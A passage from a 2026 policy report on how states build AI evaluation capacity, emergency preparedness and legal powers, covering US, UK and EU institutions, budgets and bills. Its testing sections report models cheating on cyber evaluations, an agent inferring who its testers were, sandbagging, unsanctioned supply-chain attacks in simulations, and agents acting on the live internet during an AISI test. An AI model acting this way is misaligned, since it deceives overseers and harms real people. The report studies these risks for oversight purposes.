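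AI emergencies could also move faster. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on an online forum, argues that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes. This is a prediction, but WannaCry reached 100 countries in a day without advanced AI. If an AI failure spread that fast, officials would not have a week to decide who was in charge.

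AI also changes between one exercise and the next. Influenza changed little enough between 2011 and 2016 that a five-year-old plan was still a reasonable starting point, but a plan for the AI systems of 2026 might be obsolete by 2028. A government that held AI exercises only every three years might fit just one into a short timeline. If it then took 12 months to publish the lessons, a third of that timeline would pass before local services and foreign allies could read them.

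## What evaluation capacity does a state need?

To test AI models itself, a state needs specialists, computing power, staff who can work with secrets, access to models before release, and enough independence to report unwelcome results. Few states have all of these.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and officials want to know whether it could help criminals break into a hospital's network. The developer has tested the model and found no serious danger, but officials have no independent evidence of that.

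Testing begins with an access agreement that sets which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, and who may see the results. The version matters because a finished product has safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Testers with only that version would learn how often it refuses, but not what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. In May 2026 CAISI, the American centre since renamed CAISSI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

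Evaluators usually have little time to test a model. A presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The testers next prepare a secure environment, usually a "sandbox", which is a group of computers isolated from other systems. It has to stop the model from reaching real targets and stop outsiders from reaching the model or the test questions.

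"Breaking into a hospital's computer network" is too broad to test, so specialists divide it into tasks with clear results. Some are puzzles in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable program. Others are simulated networks in which it must complete a long series of steps. These are closer to a real attack but take longer to build. Testers keep the tasks secret because a model trained on them would score misleadingly high.

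The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation) by giving it tools, adjusting its instructions and letting it try repeatedly. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed the measured ability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. In a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that low-budget tests may lead policymakers to underestimate a model. A criminal group with a bigger budget than the testers might find abilities they had missed.

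Officials also need a human comparison to interpret a model's score. Testers can time skilled people on the same tasks to show whether the model is replacing an afternoon of expert work or a month of it. They can do this before the model arrives. They can also run an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers uses the model and another works without it, but this requires the model itself and would be hard to finish in 30 days.

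Testers must check how a model got its score before they write a report. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes this point in Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis's estimate of what the American centre would cost (IFP, 2026). Evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's working to see whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was flawed. Cheating is also common, and the British institute found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

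The report should also state how much the results can prove. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Failures are harder to interpret. A model with a 26 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about once in every 20 tests. To rule out a success rate of 3 per cent with the same confidence, testers would need 100 straight failures, which takes ten times as much computing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound, since the model may be able to do more.

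Finally, officials have to use the test results. They might ask the developer for stronger safeguards, warn hospitals to repair a weakness or decide that the risk is small. This step can fail even when the testing is good. IFP says that the American agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

### What the work requires

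A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how many specialists a state would need. If five developers each submitted a model every three months and each evaluation took 30 days, there would be 20 evaluations a year, with an average of 1.6 under way at once. If the models arrived at random times, two teams would be too few 23 per cent of the time and three teams about 9 per cent. With five people per team for each of four subjects (cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour, and safeguards), three teams would employ 60. That total excludes staff to design new tests, run the computers or brief ministers. Developers also tend to release models in clusters, which would make the queues longer.

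Computing power partly substitutes for time, since testers with more machines can run more attempts in parallel. The British institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, but shares them with other researchers.

Some tests need classified expertise. A good test of whether a model could help to build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and only people who know about real weapons programmes can judge whether the model's advice would work. The AI Security Institute gave this as a reason for states to run evaluations when it explained its methods in 2024. In the United States, IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with the homeland security and energy departments, which would mean CAISI needed to hire fewer experts.

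Access to a model before release is valuable because it leaves time to act. The developer can still change the model, and hospitals can repair their systems before criminals get access to it. Once a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

Independence means that neither the developers nor ministers can change the findings. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies, and many of its best recruits once worked for them. Secrecy creates a different problem. Under the June order the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic intelligence, both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. It proposes using government-sponsored research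 centres as assessors because they already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The table compares the three main public evaluators as of December 2026.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Six small teams, none of them hiring | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
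| Budget | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million promised in October | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Legal basis | A directorate of a ministry, with no law of its own | A unit of the Commerce Department; a bill would put it into law | The AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary, before release | The Commission can demand it |

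The first two British figures come from the AI Security Institute's undated description of itself, so they may be slightly out of date. The EU figure is the least comparable, because the AI Office also employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the Commission buys some technical help from contractors. The office has the strongest legal position of the three. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the rules. But its power to demand access to models is useful only if it has people who can test them.

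CAISSI has done a lot with little money. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its problem is instability. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. At the end of September, *Careers at CAISSI*, from the centre's parent institute, NIST, listed no vacancies on any team.

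CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports, citing The Information, that in October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Being closer to the president might bring the testers more influence and money, as some supporters argue. But outsiders can't tell whether politics has altered the centre's findings if it publishes none, so resuming its public reports would do more to answer the critics than changing where it sits in government.

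### What would a full American centre cost?

Several groups have estimated what the centre would need. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, includes an itemised budget for 100 people. Of these, 35 would be experts in particular threats, including ten each for cyber attacks and biology, and 20 would be general evaluators and AI scientists. Ten information security specialists would protect the work, and the remaining 35 would lead, run the office or deal with companies and other agencies.

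IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. The limited version would run basic evaluations and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. The equipped version could carry out all the tasks set for the centre in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

| Proposal | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | – | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | – | $27 million |
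| CNAS | 100 | $59.2 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | – | $67 to 155 million, plus $155 to 275 million to set up |
| IFP, equipped | 184 | At least $84 million |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | – | $100 million |

Under IFP's cost model, the larger version's budget of $84 million pays for 184 staff. Each employee costs about $351,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 for benefits and other costs. IFP adds 10 per cent for overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contracts, grants and computing power.

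CNAS and IFP assume nearly the same cost per employee, so they disagree mainly about how much work the centre should do itself. CNAS sets aside $20 million, a third of its budget, for contracts, grants, events and travel. IFP's rates imply about $7 million for contracts and grants. A government in a hurry might prefer the CNAS mix, because it can sign a contract faster than it can hire staff.

Both budgets may set aside too little for computing power. CNAS allows $5 million, and IFP's 8 per cent comes to just under $6 million. Those figures look small given the British warning that the most informative tests may be expensive, though the centre could reduce the cost by using other agencies' machines. Neither budget has a line for a secure building. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* does propose dedicated high-security computing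 facilities, which probably account for much of its set-up cost.

The money is far from certain. A House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The figure of $100 million a year comes from a separate discussion draft, described by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Passing either one would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to vote again to provide the money. IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could meanwhile move money from other parts of its standards institute.

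### What British testers found in 2026

The AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations are the best public example of what a state evaluation body produces. In spring the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of those simulations. In a narrow set of cyber tests, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every few months, and the latest models were ahead of the institute's trend.

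Other results show how far these abilities have spread. On cyber tasks, the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In July the institute and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still trailed the leading American closed models. A security ministry can use these results to estimate how long it has, perhaps half a year, before attackers can download an ability that only a closed model has today.

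In September the institute studied what GPT-6 Astra does without being asked. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A developer might also have found this, but would have had less reason to tell the public.

When the institute's chair arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one AI researcher, and about a year later the institute had more than 30 (AI Security Institute, 2024). By February 2024, three months after its launch, it had begun testing models before their release. A new institute can therefore do something useful quickly, although Britain recruited before most other governments were competing for the same people.

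### The limits of testing

Tests become less useful as models improve, because once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer show which is more capable or by how much. The best models are close to this point on METR's software tasks, and METR gave three different readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one. Whether a government acted or waited could depend on which reading it used as a trigger.

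IFP's budget assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre can later move the engineers who wrote them to other work. That may be true of a test for hidden flaws in a foreign model, but it looks too optimistic for tests of cyber ability, given that two models completed one of Britain's long simulations within months of each other. A state should expect to keep paying people to write harder tests.

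Models may also notice that someone is testing them. In April the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the history of its research. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of them, although the experiment did not show that the agent behaved differently because of what it inferred. A model that was aware of testers could behave well only while they were watching, or hide an ability by failing on purpose, known as "sandbagging". The institute has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

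Testing can itself do harm. On 28 July the AI Security Institute discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Institute figures reported by Cyber Daily show that testers ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from a single model.

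The agents had no explicit instructions about what not to do online, one of five factors that the institute thinks may have contributed, according to Out-Law. The institute ended the tests and began an investigation within an hour of finding the activity. By October it had changed its security and said more work remained.

Repeating the challenge was probably important to the discovery. If every run had carried the same risk, a team that ran it only five times would have had about a two in three chance of seeing nothing unusual. But each extra run could also have harmed somebody, so the incident is a strong argument for building the secure environment before running more tests. Sealing off the internet would make testing safer, but testers would learn less about what a model does with real access. A realistic copy of the internet would reduce this conflict, though it would be expensive to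 build and a capable model might recognise it as a copy.

### What to build first on each timeline

On a short timeline, a government should borrow staff and hire contractors. American agencies can lend staff to one another, and IFP notes that they can also buy evaluations from CAISI. Government-sponsored research centres already have staff with security clearances and contracts with the defence department. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a part-time reserve of technologists, which would let a state call on people who won't leave their jobs in industry. The government still needs a few permanent specialists of its own to write the contracts and judge the results. It should also ask whether contractors earn money from the developers whose models they would test.

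On a medium timeline, the better investment is for the state to have its own institute. It can maintain secret tests, build a record of past models and earn the trust of companies and allies. Pay is a large obstacle. Mahmood says the American government struggles to compete with industry for staff because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their investments. IFP proposes paying senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum. A state that can't match these salaries might share testers with its allies.

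A long timeline gives governments time to support measurement science, or research into what a test result predicts about a model's behaviour outside the test. Testers still lack good ways to decide, for example, how many failures show that a model lacks an ability, or whether a model is underperforming on purpose. A university programme started now would train people to work on these problems in the 2030s. Little of this would help if advanced AI arrived in 2028, but a government that never funded the research could spend a decade replacing outdated tests with new ones that have the same faults.

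These choices differ in emphasis, and a government could start on all of them at once. For example, a contract signed in 2027 could require the contractor to train the institute's first recruits, so that the state keeps some of the expertise when the contract ends.

### Does testing matter without the power to act?

Critics can fairly object that a test changes little if the government can't act on the result. Neither the British nor the American body can stop a release, so a company could receive a worrying result and still release the model on schedule. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's main public report as a shared evidence base that improves public understanding, which is different from deciding what to do about a particular model.

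Governments can take steps that don't involve the developer. They can tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix, move money to cyber defence or stop their own departments from using a model. Developers also make some changes voluntarily, and the British institute says it supports companies' safety decisions. Outsiders can rarely check how much difference this support makes, because nobody publishes what the companies would have done without it.

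Testing also prepares a state to use stronger powers later. CNAS recommends that American officials plan now for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary arrangements fail. It expects these arrangements to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. To enforce a law that restricts models above some level of danger, a state needs people who can measure that level. If it began hiring them only after passing the law, it would lose a year or more.

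A bill introduced in Congress in November shows how a government's power over AI models can depend on having enough testers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers could leave the government unable to hold back a dangerous model.

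## Which institutions and legal powers should exist in advance?

A government can hire testers, open reporting channels and draft legal powers before it knows which rules AI will need. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that democratic governments should do this now, at almost any cost, and put off most detailed regulation until they know more. Their critics include people who would rather governments left AI developers alone and people who want binding restrictions before anyone builds more dangerous systems.

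### Build the powers, postpone the rules

The strategy rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
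4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so a government can't wait until the systems exist.

The first assumption is easy to accept because even the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who expects AGI around 2050, doesn't rule it out within a decade. The fourth assumption, about lead times, matters most. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate too harshly, or so incompetently that it burdens companies without protecting anyone.

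Their first priority is information. A transparency duty requires a company to publish facts about its models, which outside researchers can check. A reporting duty requires it to inform a government office in confidence, so it can include details that would help thieves or rivals if published. The burden can be light. A federal rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once such duties work, the two researchers would add independent audits of each company's safety plan.

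Employees may know about a danger before it appears in any report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. An engineer on another team might have no protection unless the company had broken a law, and releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills might not break one. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers even if nobody had broken the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that whistleblowers may also need payment, because speaking up can damage their careers.

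Legal definitions can go out of date quickly. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had apparently spent less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments, on the final training run of the base model behind one of the world's best systems. A regulator could have changed the threshold with a new rule, whereas the legislature would have had to pass another law. Winter and Bullock therefore want regulators to write and update such definitions.

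Their other measures include government and independent testing. Companies would also have to meet standards for protecting models from theft before they could win federal contracts. They also propose that governments hire more experts than current rules require, as a reserve for a sudden crisis.

### Is almost any price worth paying?

Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of wasting its funding and a 5 per cent chance of some positive impact would justify its cost a thousand times over.

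That depends on how large the impact is. A $100 million programme with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much. A slightly better security standard would also count as a positive impact, but it wouldn't be worth $2 trillion.

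Breaking even is also too low a bar when proposals compete. If a second programme cost the same and had a 10 per cent chance of the same benefit, the government should fund that one first. With unlimited money it could fund both, but it would soon run out of people. Suppose a state can recruit only 40 qualified specialists in the next two years. If a new reporting office takes 20 of them, only 20 are left for the testing institute. Higher salaries would attract more, but some would come from the safety teams of AI companies, where they may already be doing useful work. Political capital is limited too. By the researchers' count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a fight over one AI measure could easily displace another.

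The 5 per cent argument also assumes that the other 95 per cent of outcomes are harmless. If the programme has a 5 per cent chance of a benefit and a 1 per cent chance of a harm five times as large, its expected value is zero before subtracting its cost. The obvious such harm is misuse of government power. Winter and Bullock themselves cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

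They take this seriously, so their list leaves out any expansion of emergency powers. They suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would first require a reliable way to test whether a system does. Their spending rule covers only realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

With that restriction, the case for spending much more than the United States does now is strong. The measures on their list cost little compared with a national budget, and the cheapest ones, such as a confidential reporting line, could be worthwhile even if advanced AI were decades away. But the argument doesn't provide a way to choose among the measures, so a finance ministry would still need a method like Davis's to compare them within a budget. The researchers also accept that most of the work would be redundant if AI progress plateaued. In that case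 the government would regret a large programme more than a small one.

### The case for leaving developers alone

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards, but would not write special rules for AI.

Some historical cases support this view. Heavy regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive in many places, and air pollution from the fuels used instead may have caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The American government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Laws against fraud, negligence and computer crime also already apply to companies that use AI.

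A supporter of Thierer could add that light duties tend to grow, because once an agency has staff and powers, its officials have reasons to find uses for them. California's 2025 law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The main federal bill of 2026 would add a register of developers, government-licensed inspectors and fines of up to $1 million a day.

Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without government interference. They argue that governments will also step in if AI acquires comparable military uses, and that the remaining question is whether they will do so competently. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise new powers will never be abused. He expects companies to benefit from a competent regulator anyway, since a surge of public alarm could otherwise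 produce something worse. Egan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which they say set nuclear power back by decades.

The reply is convincing to someone who expects AI to matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did. People who doubt that have less reason to abandon permissionless innovation. The two researchers acknowledge that the disagreement is often really about how far AI will advance.

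### The case for binding rules first

Supporters of precaution can use the argument from lead times against Winter and Bullock, because passing a law such as the EU's AI Act takes years, just as building capacity does. A government with excellent testers but no power to stop a dangerous model would have to persuade its legislature to grant that power during a crisis. By then the developers might be richer and more influential, and hospitals and businesses might depend on the model. Some harms would also be irreversible, so waiting for the first one before legislating could be too late.

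In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several related plans.

Winter and Bullock object that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that bad rules are hard to remove. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall risk, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They also point out that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a small chance of immense harm must be weighed against the chance of immense benefit. That is a good objection, but it applies equally to their own claim that a small chance of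 benefit justifies almost any sacrifice.

Their political argument has held up less well. In April they wrote that neither a treaty banning frontier AI nor a moratorium on building data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. In November, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These restrictions are local, and a national ban would still need a president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but the votes suggest that the politics can change within months.

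Supporters of precaution are right that some powers must exist before a crisis. Legislators can write those powers into law now without deciding which systems to restrict, if they tie any restrictions to a condition that officials can measure later.

### When should the powers apply?

Egan and colleagues divide a government's preparation into three capacities. The first is situational awareness, the ability to detect new AI risks and opportunities and understand what they mean. To improve it, they propose better information from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a single agency to lead on AI risks. The second is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly as threats change. For this they propose a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, regular reports to Congress, and advance plans for particular AI scenarios. The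 third is incident response, the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong, which requires agencies and companies to have practised together.

Even with all three in place, a government could argue for months about whether a danger was serious enough to justify using its powers. If-then commitments settle part of that argument in advance by tying a duty to a measured threshold. Several frontier developers have already made such commitments voluntarily, and Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could turn them into law.

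A law could restrict a model to vetted customers if the model completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in at least three of ten attempts, and lift the restriction once testers have checked its safeguards. The legislature would also have to decide who runs the test, which tools the model gets and how much computing power it may use, because a developer could keep a model below the threshold by testing it with few tools or little computing power.

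The number of attempts also affects how reliable the test is. With ten attempts, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time in the long run would trigger the duty in about a third of tests, and a model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would fail to trigger it in about one test in six. If the threshold were 30 successes in 100 attempts, each error would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, but the test would cost ten times as much.

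The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time to carry out the duty. If the ability doubled every four months and the safeguard took a year to install, the trigger would have to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. For a safeguard that took two years, it would have to be set at one sixty-fourth, and many harmless models might set it off. CSET says that even developing the option of protecting some models against theft by foreign governments could take years, so that work should begin now. Restricting which customers can use a model can wait for a trigger, because a developer could do it in days.

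CSET also warns that companies may feel pressure to release models that cross their own risk thresholds, because competitors might release similar ones anyway. A legal duty would relieve some of that pressure by binding domestic competitors too, though not developers beyond the law's reach.

### Who has to report what?

The table compares the main legal powers and proposals in December 2026.

| Law or agreement | Who must report what | How fast | To whom | What the authorities can do |
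|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Demand documents, test the model, require its restriction or withdrawal, impose fines |
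| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | Review reports; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act; applies from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers: safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Review reports; the state can seek fines |
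| Illinois SB 315; passed in 2026 | Frontier developers: details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Federal FRONTIER Act; a bill, not yet law | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Commerce Department; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement | Review reports and seek fines; suspend a model in an emergency |
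| White House accord; signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies: voluntary promises on internal controls and outside auditors | No legal deadline | No legal recipient | Nothing that a court could enforce |

The California deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and the federal ones from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The EU and New York rows are less certain, and anyone who must comply should check them against the current law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois, but the bill's deadlines need checking against the final text.

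Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has stolen the files of its best model. The developer should notify New York by Thursday 4 February. The EU's code allows five days for reporting a serious security breach, so the developer should notify the AI Office by Saturday 6 February. It might not notify California's emergency office until 16 February unless lives were at immediate risk. Neither state's law would let officials order a cloud company to shut down a stolen copy.

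Each deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore report an incident long after it happened without missing the deadline, so governments need audits as well as reporting duties.

The FRONTIER Act would cover four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's files, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. A forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four require no harm, so officials would learn about near misses. The bill's reporting deadline is much shorter than the 15 days in an earlier draft. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which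 could help a government notice an acceleration before the public does.

The bill is weaker on definitions. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If cheaper methods produced a dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law, which is the problem Winter and Bullock want to avoid. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill published by Senator Mark Warner instead covers models that perform, or could be modified to perform, well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. That definition would adapt better to new technology, but a developer might not know whether it was covered until someone had tested the model.

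### How long would new powers take?

CSET says the American government could take many useful steps with its existing powers and resources. Intelligence agencies can already share security advice with AI companies, and officials can develop best practices with industry. Steps like these can start within months, but a later government can stop them just as quickly, as happened with the Biden reporting rule. A statute takes longer to pass but is harder to undo.

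A statute could take more than two years to produce its first full inspection report. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027. The Commerce Department would have until 28 December 2027 to open its reporting channel, and developers would have until July 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed inspector within a year of the government licensing the first one able to take the work. If that first licence came in April 2028, they would have until April 2029 to hire an inspector, and the first full report might not arrive until October 2029, two months before the end of a short timeline.

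The inspectors would be private organisations that the developers choose. Winter and Bullock support the idea in principle because private bodies can hire and adapt faster than governments, but they say a capable public office must still supervise the inspectors. The bill would require inspectors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and officials could revoke the licence of one that missed serious problems. But the inspectors would have to judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

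The bill is some way from becoming law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no progress since its referral to committees that day. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its co-author Lori Trahan is rewriting it to add more incident reporting and audits of AI that helps build new models, and may proceed without Obernolte, a Republican. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

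### Should a federal law replace state laws?

Only states have imposed binding reporting duties on frontier developers in the United States, so a federal law that overrides those duties could reduce the government's powers in the short run. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have limited state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

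Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one national standard because states may define AI products differently and small businesses can least afford to comply with many sets of rules. His group estimates that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. On the other side, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A three-year limit passed in March 2027 would last until March 2030, three months after the end of a short timeline.

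The federal government can already influence states without a statute. Fiefia's bill, which would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Winter and Bullock agree that frontier AI should mainly be a federal responsibility. They would replace a state duty only when a federal one is ready to take over, because Congress passes so few laws that a gap could last for years. Even a well-designed federal law could leave a short gap. If the FRONTIER Act cancelled California's and New York's reporting duties on the day it passed, there might be no government office in the United States entitled to a report until the federal channel opened, which could take up to six months. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state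 duties in force until the federal channel opens.

### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The FRONTIER Act would attach one to its strongest power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would also receive every order.

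This fills a gap in *Radical Optionality*, which leaves out new emergency powers even though it accepts that governments might have to act at short notice. On a short timeline, a government could need such a power before it had time to debate one.

The expiry date offers limited protection because the secretary could renew an order after making a new finding of danger. The summary includes no limit on renewals, so a government could suspend a company's model for years, 90 days at a time. Congress could guard against this by requiring its own vote after the first renewal. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law to avoid the hearing, but they could still act against the company for some other stated reason.

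Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to supervise regulators. White House supervision does not protect against a president who wants to misuse the regulators' powers, so much depends on Congress and the courts. Independent agencies may offer less protection than they once did. A reader commenting on Bullock's article notes that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, at will.

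Sunset clauses are less suitable for the offices that collect reports and test models. Few specialists would leave a secure job for an office that might close in two years, and an office that lost its staff at each renewal would never build up the experience it needs. A legislature could make the office permanent and put expiry dates only on its powers to restrict companies.

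## Who acts in an AI emergency?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but a report helps only if the office that receives it knows what to do next. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to work out what such a plan would need. It examined the US government's readiness for three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's files, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The response to each would involve roughly the same steps: noticing the problem, telling the government, finding the cause, deciding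 what to do, containing the damage, informing the public and restoring normal service. The steps can overlap, and officials may have to contain an incident before they understand it.

### Two incidents in 2026

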